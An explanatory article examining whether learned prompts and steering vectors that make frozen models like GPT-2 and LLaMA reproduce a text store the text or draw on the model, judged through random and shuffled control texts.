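# Random and Shuffled Text as Controls: Does a Learned Prompt Memorise Its Target or Use the Language Model?

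## How one vector can make a frozen model repeat a text, and why the result is ambiguous

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early model that appears in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

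$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To write new text, the software picks a next token, appends it, and runs the model again.

A language model represents each input token as a vector called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in this case, and each layer rewrites the vector at every position using the positions before it. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states, and the last one at each position determines the probabilities for the next token. The model accepts any vector of 768 numbers as input, even one that isn't the embedding of a real token, and researchers have found single vectors that make a model reproduce a chosen text word for word.

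The recipe is short. Take a trained model and freeze it, so that its weights cannot change. Choose a text, the target sequence. Start from a vector z of random numbers, feed it to the model together with the target, and read off the probability of each target token. Then use gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to adjust the numbers in z so that those probabilities rise. Repeat a few hundred or a few thousand times. The goal is the vector that makes the target as probable as possible:

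$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},z)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum and doesn't change which z is best. Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, used this objective with an LSTM, an older kind of language model that carries a running state from word to word. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2. Later papers mostly put a minus sign in front and minimise it as a loss. Each text gets its own vector, trained from scratch.

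This works well when the model is large enough. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) cut a blog post into chunks of 1,000 characters, about 213 tokens each, and trained one vector per chunk. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, reproduced all 20 chunks exactly. It also reproduced all 20 chunks of a Spanish university website, at about 237 tokens each. Training a vector for one of the blog chunks took about 700 steps on average, or roughly two minutes on a single processor. GPT-2 reproduced none of the 20 long blog chunks, but it reproduced 11 of 20 when the chunks were only 100 characters long.

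### Where the vector goes

One of the two main places to put z is the input, where token embeddings would go. There it is called a learned prompt, and the model processes it like an extra token at the start of the text. The idea comes from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), which trained such "soft prompts" on labelled examples to make a frozen model perform a task. Recovery experiments deliberately overfit the prompt to a single text.

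The software adds a steering vector deeper in the model, to the hidden states at some layer. This difference in position matters a lot. In the 2022 GPT-2 experiments, Subramani and colleagues added one vector in the middle of the network at every token position and scored 100 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with the target. With one learned prompt vector of the same size instead, they scored 81.7 on the part of their data that came from books. Even fifty prompt vectors reached only 98.5.

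"Steering vector" has another meaning, which can confuse anyone who comes to these papers from recent work on controlling models. *Activation Addition*, the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), uses no gradient descent. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) extends this from one pair of prompts to a whole dataset of pairs. In the version that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives, the vector at a layer is the average, over N pairs, of the hidden state for a response that shows some behaviour minus the hidden state for one that does not:

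$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-})$$

A vector of this kind pushes the model toward a trait, such as a more positive tone. Because it isn't fitted to the wording of a particular text, people rarely ask whether it has stored one. That question is unavoidable when gradient descent fits a vector to a single text.

### What counts as recovery

Researchers test recovery in two ways, which can give very different results. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts one token at a time and is always given the correct preceding tokens, even if it predicted them wrongly. Under greedy decoding, the model starts from the vector and takes the most probable token at each step, so its own mistakes become part of its input.

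If teacher-forced accuracy is perfect, greedy decoding reproduces the whole text, because each step receives the same input as it would under teacher forcing. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) gives this as the condition for regenerating the text from the learned vector. A few errors can be enough to prevent this. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for Llama 3.1 8B on passages from books and measured 99.1% accuracy under teacher forcing, but greedy decoding from the same vectors recovered 0.4%. The few errors fell on the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the model generated a different text.

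Teacher forcing also overstates the vector's contribution because it gives the model the correct preceding words. A decent model gets many tokens of ordinary English right from those words alone.

Once there is an output to compare with the target, three scores are common. Suppose a target of ten tokens comes back with only the fourth one wrong:

- Exact match counts only texts that come back without any error, so this one scores 0.
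- Prefix match is the share of the target recovered before the first mistake, here 30%.
- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at runs of one, two, three and four tokens in the output and asks what share of them also occur in the target. The shares here are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7. Their geometric mean gives a score of about 66 out of 100. (There is also a penalty for outputs that are too short.)

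The same output can look like a failure or a fair success, depending on the metric. In the 2019 LSTM study by Subramani and colleagues, the printed formula for exact match averages over tokens, but the reported figures almost certainly count whole sentences. One of the small models scores 38.5 on exact match and 46.4 on prefix match. A token average could not be lower than the prefix score, because every token in a correct prefix is also a correct token.

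### Three ways to get a perfect score

Suppose, then, that greedy decoding returns the target without a single error. Where did the text come from?

The text may be stored in the vector, which is large enough to hold it. Subramani and colleagues calculate that a GPT-2 steering vector takes up 1,536 bytes at 16 bits per number, while a text of 128 words takes about 896 bytes as plain characters. On this account, gradient descent has encoded the text in the vector z in a form that the frozen model happens to be able to decode.

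The model may instead have supplied much of the text through ordinary prediction. After "on the other", the word "hand" is likely, so the vector doesn't need to encode it. If the model can predict enough of the text, the vector only needs to set the topic and correct the predictions that would otherwise be wrong. This can happen even with a text that wasn't in the model's training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before.

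The remaining possibility is that the model recalls the target from pretraining. If the target was in the training data, perhaps many times, the weights may already store it, and the vector may be little more than a cue, like the title of a poem to someone who has learned it by heart.

All of these explanations can be true of a single recovery. For example, if the text is the first page of a much-reprinted novel, the vector might encode the first few words, and the model might then complete the famous opening sentence because its weights already store it. The model could predict some of the more routine passages from ordinary grammar and rely on the vector again for an unusual surname. The score is 100% however much each source contributed.

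The vocabulary adds to the ambiguity, since "memorisation" is the usual word for two of the three. When Subramani and colleagues asked in 2019 whether their method was just memorising, they meant storing the text in the vector, with no contribution from the language model. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, use the word for recall from pretraining. Both groups report that memorisation does not explain their results, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Subramani and colleagues take this to mean that the language model helps produce the text, whereas Kuratov and colleagues also claim that the vector can hold texts that are completely new to the model.

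The 2022 GPT-2 study began from the hypothesis that the information needed to produce a sentence "is already encoded within the model". Perfect recovery supports this only to the extent that the model, rather than the vector, supplied the sentence. If the vector carried it, the experiment shows that GPT-2 can decode a well-chosen input, but is little evidence of what GPT-2 had learned of that sentence. The same problem arises when someone trains a vector until a model recites a chapter, then offers the recitation as proof that the weights contained the chapter. Morris and colleagues argue more generally that people can coerce language models into producing almost any string, so the output alone does not prove memorisation.

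### Counting surprise in bits

We can use surprisal to measure how much of a text the model could have supplied. The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/16 has 4 bits, and a token the model is sure of has 0 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum over its tokens, which is approximately the fewest bits needed to send the text to someone who has the same model.

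Four bits per token is a reasonable figure for ordinary prose and an older model. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that the large GPT-2 has a perplexity of 16.44 on a test set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, and the base-2 logarithm of 16.44 is 4.04. At 4 bits each, then, twenty tokens of natural text cost

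20 × 4 = 80 bits.

Now draw twenty tokens uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. Each is one of 50,257 equally likely options, and log₂ 50,257 is about 15.6, so the twenty cost on average at least

20 × 15.6 = 312 bits.

The "at least" is there because no model can average fewer than 15.6 bits per token here, and a model that expects English will average more. For example, suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, both equally likely. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 needs 1 bit per token. A model that gives one of them a probability of 0.9 needs only 0.15 bits for that token but 3.32 for the other, which raises the average to 1.74.

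To make recovery nearly certain, the vector has to remove about 80 bits of surprisal from one text and 312 or more from the other, though a table of results might list them as equal because both are twenty tokens long. The amount removed is the vector's information gain, which Kuratov and colleagues found to be roughly constant for most of the models they tested. Surprisal does not separate all three explanations, though, because a passage memorised in the weights also has very low surprisal after its opening words. A low total may therefore reflect the model's general ability to predict text, recall from pretraining, or a mixture.

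### The logic of a control text

The standard way to distinguish between the explanations is to test a target text that lacks one property of ordinary language. The researcher trains a new vector for this text, using the same model and procedure, and checks whether the recovery score is lower than for the ordinary text.

Similar controls had already proved useful in interpretability research. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as part of speech from a model's hidden states. A high score may only mean that the probe itself is good at learning. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore introduced tasks with random labels that only the probe could learn. The real score minus the control score is called "selectivity", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the remedy for this problem.

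Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained prompt vectors to draw facts, such as the birthplace of Dante, out of BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Their vectors reached 48.6% accuracy on a standard set of facts, compared with 42.2% for the best earlier search method. Some of that accuracy came from what the prompts had learned in training rather than from facts stored in BERT. A simple word-counting classifier, fitted to the same training examples without a language model, got 24.6%. It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Zhong and colleagues also trained prompts for a copy of the network with random weights, which could not contain any facts, and still got a fair number of right answers.

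Control texts apply the same reasoning to the target and leave the model unchanged. A gibberish control, with tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, removes nearly everything the model could use, including grammar, common words and the way word pieces fit together. A shuffled control keeps the tokens of a real text but shuffles their order. A random-word control keeps whole words intact but chooses them at random. Most controls remove more than one thing at a time, which complicates the comparison.

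If vectors recover gibberish as well as they recover prose of the same length, recovery at that length does not require knowledge of language. If vectors recover the prose but not the gibberish, the model's knowledge of language probably contributed. Neither result shows how a particular English sentence was recovered. Recovering twenty random tokens shows that a vector can store about 300 bits, but the vector for an English sentence may not store every word, because it does not need to store words the model would have predicted anyway.

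Ruling out recall from pretraining requires a different control, a text too new to have been in the training data. Sastre and Rosá chose a recent blog post for this reason. Their 20 exact recoveries from Llama 3.1 8B are therefore unlikely to be recitation, but the post was fluent technical English, and the model could have predicted much of it.

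## The first controls: random and shuffled text with an LSTM and with GPT-2

The gibberish control seems to have entered this research through peer review. Subramani and colleagues submitted their 2019 LSTM study to NeurIPS, where one reviewer called it "disingenuous" to speak of arbitrary sentences when the test sentences came from the same news collection as the training data. The group responded with results on sentences from TED talks and sequences of random tokens. The reviewer found the comparison "intriguing" and raised the paper's score.

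### News, TED talks and random tokens in an LSTM

An LSTM carries information forward from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Subramani and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs of three sizes on 50 million sentences of news and then froze them. For each test sentence, they searched for a vector z, which they added to the hidden state at every time step so that it stayed available for the whole sentence instead of fading as the state changed.

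They searched with nonlinear conjugate gradient descent, a more specialised method than the usual optimisers for training neural networks. They decoded with beam search, which extends several likely partial sentences at once and returns the most probable one. With the largest model and a vector of 4,096 numbers, they recovered 99% of the news sentences exactly.

Larger models also needed smaller vectors to reach a given level of recovery. This trend fits two explanations. The model may supply part of the sentence, in which case a better predictor leaves less for the vector to specify. Or a larger LSTM, which also has a larger state, may be better at decoding whatever the vector contains.

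Recovery of the TED talks was nearly perfect, even though the models had trained only on news. Recall from pretraining is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for whole sentences. The models' ability to predict text could still have helped, since a talk and a news report share most of their grammar and common vocabulary.

For the random control, Subramani and colleagues drew 50 sequences of random tokens. Recovery remained good on short sequences but fell quickly beyond 25 tokens. If the vector simply stored tokens, with each taking up the same space, random sequences should have been recovered as well as news text. The researchers concluded that memorisation (storage in the vector) cannot "fully explain" their results.

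The word "fully" matters because some short random sequences were recovered, and the LSTM had no way to predict them, so they must have been stored somewhere. The reviewer's summary, "arbitrary *sentences* and not arbitrary strings", is too strong for the same reason. Random tokens also have a much higher surprisal than news, so random and news sequences of equal length are not equally difficult to recover.

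### The same control on GPT-2, with a smaller vector

A year later, Subramani and Suresh (2020) ran the experiment on GPT-2 in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*. Their vector had 768 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the LSTM study, and they optimised it with Adam. They tried adding it at the embeddings, at every layer, and just before the output. Adding it at all three recovered ordinary sentences of up to 100 words with an average BLEU of 98.4.

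They ran each search from four random starting points. With the vector added only at the embeddings, the average BLEU was 44.6, but it rose to 71.9 when only the best of the four attempts for each sentence was counted. So for many sentences, some searches missed a better vector that another search found. A low score on a control text could therefore mean either that no vector can produce the text or only that gradient descent did not find one.

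Subramani and Suresh made 64 gibberish sequences, eight in each of eight length bands. Ordinary text scored higher than gibberish at every vector size they tried. They concede that the gibberish scores "seem high" for the larger vectors but note that the error was five times the error on real text. If that ratio holds for the full 768-number vector, an error of 1.6 BLEU points on real text implies an error of about 8 on gibberish, or a BLEU of about 92.

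GPT-2 recovered more random text from one vector than the LSTM, which had struggled beyond 25 random tokens even with a vector five times as large. The LSTM's limit was therefore evidently not a general limit on what a vector can hold. The model, the search method and the places where the vector was inserted all differed between the experiments, so their effects can't be separated. Kuratov and colleagues later used a larger model to recover nearly 800 random tokens from a single learned prompt vector.

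Subramani and Suresh concluded that "although our representations memorize, they also leverage the language model". The score of around 92 on gibberish supports the claim about memorization, and the gap between gibberish and real text supports the claim that the representations also use the language model.

### Finding a steering vector, step by step

People usually cite the 2022 study by Subramani and colleagues for these controls. It uses the smallest GPT-2, which the paper lists at 117 million weights, and one vector of 768 numbers per sentence. The sentences come from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. The researchers drew 64 sentences from each source, eight from each of eight length bands ranging from 5–10 words to 40–128.

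Their algorithm is the usual gradient descent from a random starting vector. On each pass, the program computes a cross-entropy loss L, which falls as the target tokens become more probable. It then works backwards through the frozen network to find how L would change with each of the 768 numbers, and moves z a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

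η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. (The published pseudocode has a plus sign where the minus should be, presumably by mistake, since a plus would increase the loss.) The loop runs for at most 500 passes. To test the result, the researchers give GPT-2 only a beginning-of-sentence marker and z, then decode greedily until the model produces an end marker or reaches its maximum of 1,024 tokens.

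Where z was added in the network, and at which steps, had a large effect on recovery. Each of GPT-2's twelve layers has a self-attention part, in which every position gathers information from the positions before it, followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Subramani and colleagues tried adding z after each part of each layer, at the embeddings, and just before the output. For some of these places, they compared adding z at every step with adding it only at the first. The BLEU scores below are averaged over all four sources, and the layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

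| Place of the vector | Every step | First step only |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 34.0 | not reported |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after feed-forward | 100 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100 | 91.7 |
| Just before the output | 6.7 | not reported |

The middle of the network works best. With z added at every step, though, any single place from the feed-forward part of layer 0 to the feed-forward part of layer 10 scored above 95, and only the two ends did badly.

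The failure at the output end has a simple explanation. The last operation in GPT-2 multiplies the final hidden state h at position t by a fixed matrix W, which gives one score per vocabulary token. If we add z just before that, the scores become

$$W(h_t+z)=Wh_t+Wz$$

Because the term Wz is the same at every position, the vector can make "turkey" more likely throughout the sentence, but it cannot make "turkey" likely at the fifth word and "sandwich" at the sixth. For that, z has to go in early enough for the later layers to combine it with information about the position and the preceding words. Subramani and colleagues say more generally that the model has very little capacity above this place.

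The poor result at the embeddings is harder to explain. Subramani and colleagues suspect that this layer captures only low-level information. That can hardly be the whole reason, because a single learned prompt vector of the same size, which also enters at the embeddings, scored 81.7 on the book sentences. One difference is that the steering vector shifts every token's embedding by the same amount, whereas a prompt vector has its own position, which later positions can attend to without any change to their own embeddings. The best-of-four results from 2020 suggest that some of the failures also came from unlucky searches.

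First-step injection is close to a learned prompt in this respect. It changes the hidden state only at the beginning-of-sentence marker, so every later position must get the information through self-attention in the layers above. At layer 6, this lowers the score only from 100 to 99.8.

### Books, shuffled books and gibberish

To find out whether their vectors were "memorizing arbitrary sequences without using the underlying language model at all", Subramani and colleagues compared three sets of 64 targets:

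- the 64 book sentences;
- the same sentences with their tokens in random order, so that "the desserts were very bland" might become "bland the very were desserts";
- 64 gibberish sequences of matching lengths.

The gibberish set follows the 2019 design. The shuffled set was new to this series of studies and was meant to separate the effect of word order from the effect of the words themselves. For each target, the researchers trained one vector to be injected at every step and another to be injected only at the first step, both at layer 6 after self-attention.

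Recovery was highest for books, then for shuffled text, then for gibberish. The scores for shuffled text and gibberish appear only in a chart, so most readers know the order of the results but not the size of the gaps. The size matters because a gibberish score of 90 would mean that one vector can store most random sequences of these lengths, while a score of 20 would mean that it can store very few.

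The paper draws three conclusions from this chart, and they are not equally well supported.

The evidence that the vectors are "not simply memorizing" is the gap between books and gibberish. This is good evidence against the hypothesis as the researchers framed it, that the language model plays no part at all. If the model's predictions about text made no difference, sequences of the same length should have been equally easy.

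But the paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that the method does not simply memorise the target and "instead" leverages the model. The gap cannot support "instead", because a vector that stores only the tokens GPT-2 would have got wrong stores a lot and also uses the model. Such a vector would score better on books than on gibberish, since a book sentence has fewer of those tokens. The 2020 wording, which says "also", describes the evidence better.

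Another result in the same paper suggests that the vector stores a substantial amount of the text even for ordinary sentences. When Subramani and colleagues shrank the vector from 768 numbers to 576, 384 and 192, BLEU fell from 100 to 93.9, 83.3 and 43.4. Vectors of all four sizes could recover short sentences, but the smaller ones failed on long sentences. This pattern makes sense if the vector carries part of the text, since, as the researchers note, the number of bits needed to encode a sequence grows with its length. It's not obvious why a longer sentence would need a larger vector if the vector were only a pointer to a sentence that GPT-2 could already produce.

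Some of the gibberish gap may also come from the limit of 500 training steps, because vectors for harder targets can take longer to find. Sastre and Rosá allowed up to 3,000 steps and needed an average of 1,120 for Llama 3.2 1B on 20 chunks of ordinary English, each about 23 tokens long. The model recovered 15 of the chunks. If the five failures ran to the limit, the successes took about 490 steps on average, so a limit of 500 would probably have made some of them fail. They used a different model and put the vector in a different place, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2. Still, when a GPT-2 run fails to recover a gibberish sequence within 500 steps, we can't tell whether more steps would have been enough.

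Subramani and colleagues infer from the gap between books and shuffled text that the vectors "encode some information about word order". This conclusion is true, but the gap does not establish it.

Reproducing any text exactly requires getting the word order right. The five words in "the desserts were very bland" can be arranged in 120 orders, and a method has to pick the right one whether the target is that sentence or the shuffled "bland the very were desserts". Only a few of these orders are plausible English, so for the original sentence GPT-2 already gives most of the others low probability. For the shuffled version, GPT-2 helps little or even favours the wrong orders, so the vector has to specify nearly the whole arrangement.

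The gap therefore shows that natural order is easier to reproduce than random order. If anything, it suggests that the vector for a natural sentence carries less information about order than the vector for its shuffled version, because GPT-2 supplies more of it. The best evidence that a vector can encode word order would be the shuffled sentences that GPT-2 reproduces perfectly, since their order could hardly have come from anywhere else.

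The paper says less about the remaining gap, between shuffled text and gibberish, but this gap is informative too. Neither kind of text has natural word order, but shuffled text still contains many commas and common words such as "the" and "of", and GPT-2 gives these a far higher probability than a uniform draw from 50,257 tokens would. A shuffled passage also keeps its subject, so if it has already mentioned a ship and a captain, the word "sea" is more likely than usual. The model can therefore still help predict which words appear, even though it can no longer help much with their order.

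Subramani and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that adding the vector at the first step only "may reduce unwanted memorization capability", because gibberish then fell further behind the other two sets in relative terms.

A likely reason is that first-step injection makes the vector harder to read. Injection at every step gives each position z directly at layer 6, whereas after first-step injection each later position has to retrieve what it needs from the start marker by self-attention, with only five layers left. This suffices for English because GPT-2 can predict many tokens from the preceding ones and needs the vector mainly for those it predicts poorly. In gibberish the preceding tokens are almost no help, so the model has to retrieve the complete identity of a new token at every position. Harder retrieval should therefore hurt gibberish most.

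Adding z only at the first step may also make training harder. When Subramani and colleagues did this at all layers, BLEU dropped to 91.7 even on ordinary sentences.

On either explanation, first-step injection reduces how much arbitrary text one can recover from a vector, so the paper's claim is reasonable in that sense. But the vector for a book sentence may still store as much of that sentence as before, since recovery of ordinary text at layer 6 hardly changed. To test this, one would have to measure how much the vector contributes to recovering the book sentences themselves, and the gibberish score doesn't measure that.

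### No control for learned prompts

These control results are all for steering vectors in the middle of the network. Subramani and colleagues tested their learned prompts only on the book sentences, where BLEU rose from 81.7 with one prompt vector to 94.3 with five and 98.7 with ten. Adding more vectors did not raise it further.

Fifty vectors have five times the space of ten, so lack of space is probably not why the score stayed below 100. The search, or the way GPT-2 reads information from its input, is a more likely cause. Without a gibberish or shuffled set, we can't tell how much of the 81.7 or the 98.7 depended on predictable English. Learned prompts might resemble first-step steering vectors, since both leave the later positions to fetch the information by self-attention, and so might score much lower on gibberish, but none of these studies tested this.

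The later GPT-2 results of Sastre and Rosá also lack a random-text control. On their short chunks, GPT-2 reached a teacher-forced accuracy of only 67%, which looks poor beside a BLEU of 81.7 on book sentences of up to 128 words. But the texts, metrics and training settings all differ, and the learning rate alone could greatly change how often the search succeeds.

### Similarity, sentiment and the space between sentences

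Subramani and colleagues had other reasons to think that their vectors were more than arbitrary codes. If a vector were like a zip file, a small change to the sentence could change the vector beyond recognition, and a small change to the vector would produce garbage. They ran several tests of whether steering vectors behave this way.

One test used STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. The researchers trained a vector for each sentence, measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair (how closely they point in the same direction), and compared the resulting ranking of the pairs with the ranking from human ratings. The Spearman correlation, on a scale where 100 means identical rankings, was 52. Averaging GPT-2's final hidden states over each sentence gave 26, and averaging BERT's gave 47.

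Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, which makes the zip-file picture unlikely. But this doesn't show that the text came from the model's knowledge of language rather than from the vector. Sentences with similar meanings also tend to share words, so a vector that encoded little more than a list of words might score quite well. Methods that combine fixed word vectors with suitable weights and ignore word order did much better on a related measure, with a Pearson correlation of about 72, against 51 for the steering vectors.

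The sentiment experiment is more telling. From restaurant reviews on Yelp, the researchers took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, trained a vector for each, and subtracted the average negative vector from the average positive one. They then added a multiple λ of this difference to the vector of a new negative sentence:

$$z_{\text{new}}=z+\lambda\,(\bar z_{\text{positive}}-\bar z_{\text{negative}})$$

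"The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, then became "the desserts were very tasty" at λ = 1.5. Nobody had trained a vector for that new sentence. Moving from positive to negative sentiment was less reliable. "The taste is excellent!" turned into a loop about bitter taste at 1.5 and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. "i highly recommend this place!" became "i was very disappointed", which has the right sentiment but no longer mentions the place. Overall, the method performed about as well as several autoencoders, which are models trained to turn sentences into vectors and back, but other specialised systems did much better.

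In a later study, *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) found more modest results for how well such vectors capture sentiment. They trained steering vectors of this kind for Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion weights, and compared them with activations, the hidden states recorded while the model simply read the same sentences. A classifier could tell positive from negative reviews using the trained vectors, but it did better with the activations, which also steered the sentiment of new answers more strongly. The reason may be that a trained vector mixes sentiment with all the other detail it needs to reproduce one particular sentence. The comparison is a little unfair to exact recovery, however, because Konen and colleagues kept any vector with a loss below 5. If that is an average per token in natural-log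 units, it allows vectors that give a typical target token a probability of less than 1%, so many of them may not have reproduced their sentences at all.

Subramani and colleagues also took the vectors for "all was hot and good" and "when it finally came, my turkey sandwich was kinda blah", and decoded from points on the straight line between them. Sixty per cent of the way along, GPT-2 produced a sentence about the turkey sandwich that included "my husband and I had a great time". Neither original sentence includes a husband, so that detail must have come from what GPT-2 had learned about restaurant reviews. This is about the most direct evidence of the model's contribution in these experiments.

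However, this shows the model's contribution at a point where no one had fitted the vector to a text. At the two ends of the line, where the vector returns its sentence word for word, the model's fluency could contribute a lot or only a little. Not every vector in the space produces fluent text, either. When the researchers generated 24 new vectors at random, giving each coordinate the average and spread it had across 4,000 trained ones, only five produced full sentences. The other nineteen produced single tokens or short phrases, such as "kitchen" and "appointments".

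Finally, Subramani and colleagues trained eight vectors from different random starts for each of the 64 book sentences, and for 63 of the sentences all eight gave perfect recovery. When they plotted the vectors for 20 of the sentences in two dimensions, the eight vectors for each sentence formed a tight cluster, well apart from the others. The average of the eight still recovered its sentence almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 99.4. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) later found something similar for learned input vectors. Each text had more than one such vector, and these vectors formed connected, local regions.

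Subramani and colleagues rightly take the clusters as a sign that their method is robust. But the plot contains only sentences from books, and the clusters would need a control to count as evidence about language. The same frozen network decodes every vector, so eight searches for one gibberish sequence might end up just as close together as eight searches for a line from a novel.

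## A famous book in original, scrambled and random form: the ReFT memorisation test

The GPT-2 targets were at most 128 words long. Two years later, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2024) tried natural, shuffled and random targets again, with larger models and a much longer text. *ReFT* proposes a way to adapt a frozen language model to new tasks by learning small edits to its hidden states. In an appendix, they tested how much of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* a model would reproduce after a single such edit. It reproduced 2,048 tokens, sixteen times as many as they could recover when the tokens were random.

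### One edit to one hidden state

The group's main method, LoReFT, changes a hidden state h as follows:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

R picks out a few directions in the space of hidden states, and W and b set the value that h should take along each of them. For the memorisation test, Wu and colleagues kept only one direction and dropped the Wh term. R then becomes a vector r of length one, b becomes a single number, and the edit is

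$$\Phi(h)=h+(b-r\cdot h)\,r$$

The product r·h measures how far h extends along r. The edit replaces that amount with b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. LLaMA-1 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so gradient descent learns 4,097 numbers, 4,096 for r and one for b. For the 13-billion-weight version, it learns 5,121.

With a single fixed prompt, the paper's rank-1 intervention is in effect an ordinary steering vector, and no more restrictive. The model is frozen and the prompt never changes, so h is the same every time and the edit always adds the same vector, (b − r·h)r. This can be any vector, because r sets its direction and b its length.

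They added it only at the last token of the prompt "ALIC#ID1->", and only at the layer they were testing. The model then had to continue with the opening of the book. This resembles first-step injection in GPT-2.

Training ran for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, which probably means 1,000 gradient steps because the data was a single example. The learning rate started at 0.004 and fell linearly. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure for different layers and text lengths and scored the output by prefix match.

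### Two thousand tokens of *Alice*

Both models reproduced up to 2,048 tokens of the book with a score of 100% with the edit at most of the layers. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the 7B model failed badly. Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way the model encodes positions or the maximum length of its training sequences, which for LLaMA-1 was also 2,048 tokens. If so, we can't infer from the failure how much the vector could carry. The 13B model did better at lengths up to 2,560, even though its training sequences weren't any longer, so sequence length can't be the whole explanation.

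A blog post by the same group, *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), describes the experiment as a test of how many words one edit can "store". It reports only the result for the original book and concludes that language models are very good at unpacking stored information. The documentation for the group's software, Stanford NLP's *pyreft*, has a smaller demonstration in which LLaMA-1 7B reproduces a ten-line description of the research group under greedy decoding. The documentation claims to "successfully compress the text into 4,097 parameters".

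"Compress" is an odd word here because the learned numbers take up more space than the text. They occupy about 17.5 kilobytes on disk, roughly 25 times as much as the description, which is about 700 characters long. The *Alice* passage would need about 8 kilobytes as plain text, assuming four characters per token. The vector therefore had enough room to store the whole passage, but this doesn't mean that gradient descent stored it there.

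The controls make it hard to believe that ReFT simply stores the text. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the book with its words in random order and on a sequence of random tokens, and found recovery "significantly worse" in both cases. Neither model got beyond 128 tokens on the random sequence. The paper charts the scores for the scrambled book by layer and length but gives no number in the text, so the size of that gap is known much less precisely than the results for the original book and the random tokens.

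The scrambling also differed from that in the GPT-2 study, where Subramani and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each sentence. Here the target is the beginning of a scrambled book. If the researchers scrambled the text before cutting it to length, as they describe, even a short target contains words from all over the text and is close to a random-word control with Lewis Carroll's vocabulary.

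Wu and colleagues suggest that the limit of 128 on random tokens reflects "word morphology", the way word pieces fit together. The scrambled book keeps its words whole, so the model can often predict the end of a word from its beginning. But like the shuffled sentences in the GPT-2 study, it also keeps its common words and subject, so morphology might account for only a small part of the difference between the scrambled and random scores.

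### A book from the training data

The researchers raise the main problem with comparing the original and scrambled books. *Alice* was "highly likely" in the pretraining data, they write, so recall may have helped with the original. Scrambling the words makes the text hard to predict from grammar and context, but it also makes any memory of the book useless. The gap therefore mixes the model's predictive help with its recall, and the experiment does not separate them.

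Later work has made this worry more concrete. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books various models could reproduce without a trained vector. The books, which included *Alice*, came from Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train LLaMA-1.

For each passage of 100 tokens, Cooper and colleagues gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. That may sound low, but it requires an average probability of about 87% for every one of the 50 tokens. The table gives the share of each book that lies within extracted passages:

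| Model | *Alice* | *Charlotte's Web* | *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.44% | 0.66% | 0.65% |
| LLaMA-1 13B | 18.36% | 1.47% | 0.76% |
| LLaMA-1 65B | 42.89% | 5.11% | 3.34% |
| Pythia 12B | 1.65% | 0.82% | 0.67% |

For most of the 200 books, even LLaMA-1 65B stayed below 2%. *Alice* was therefore an unlucky choice for a test of storage, since the LLaMA models can reproduce far more of it than of most books. The last row shows Pythia, whose training data also included Books3, yet it can reproduce very little of *Alice*. So a book's presence in the training data doesn't by itself mean that a model can recite it. Running the ReFT test on Pythia with the same text would have involved much less recall.

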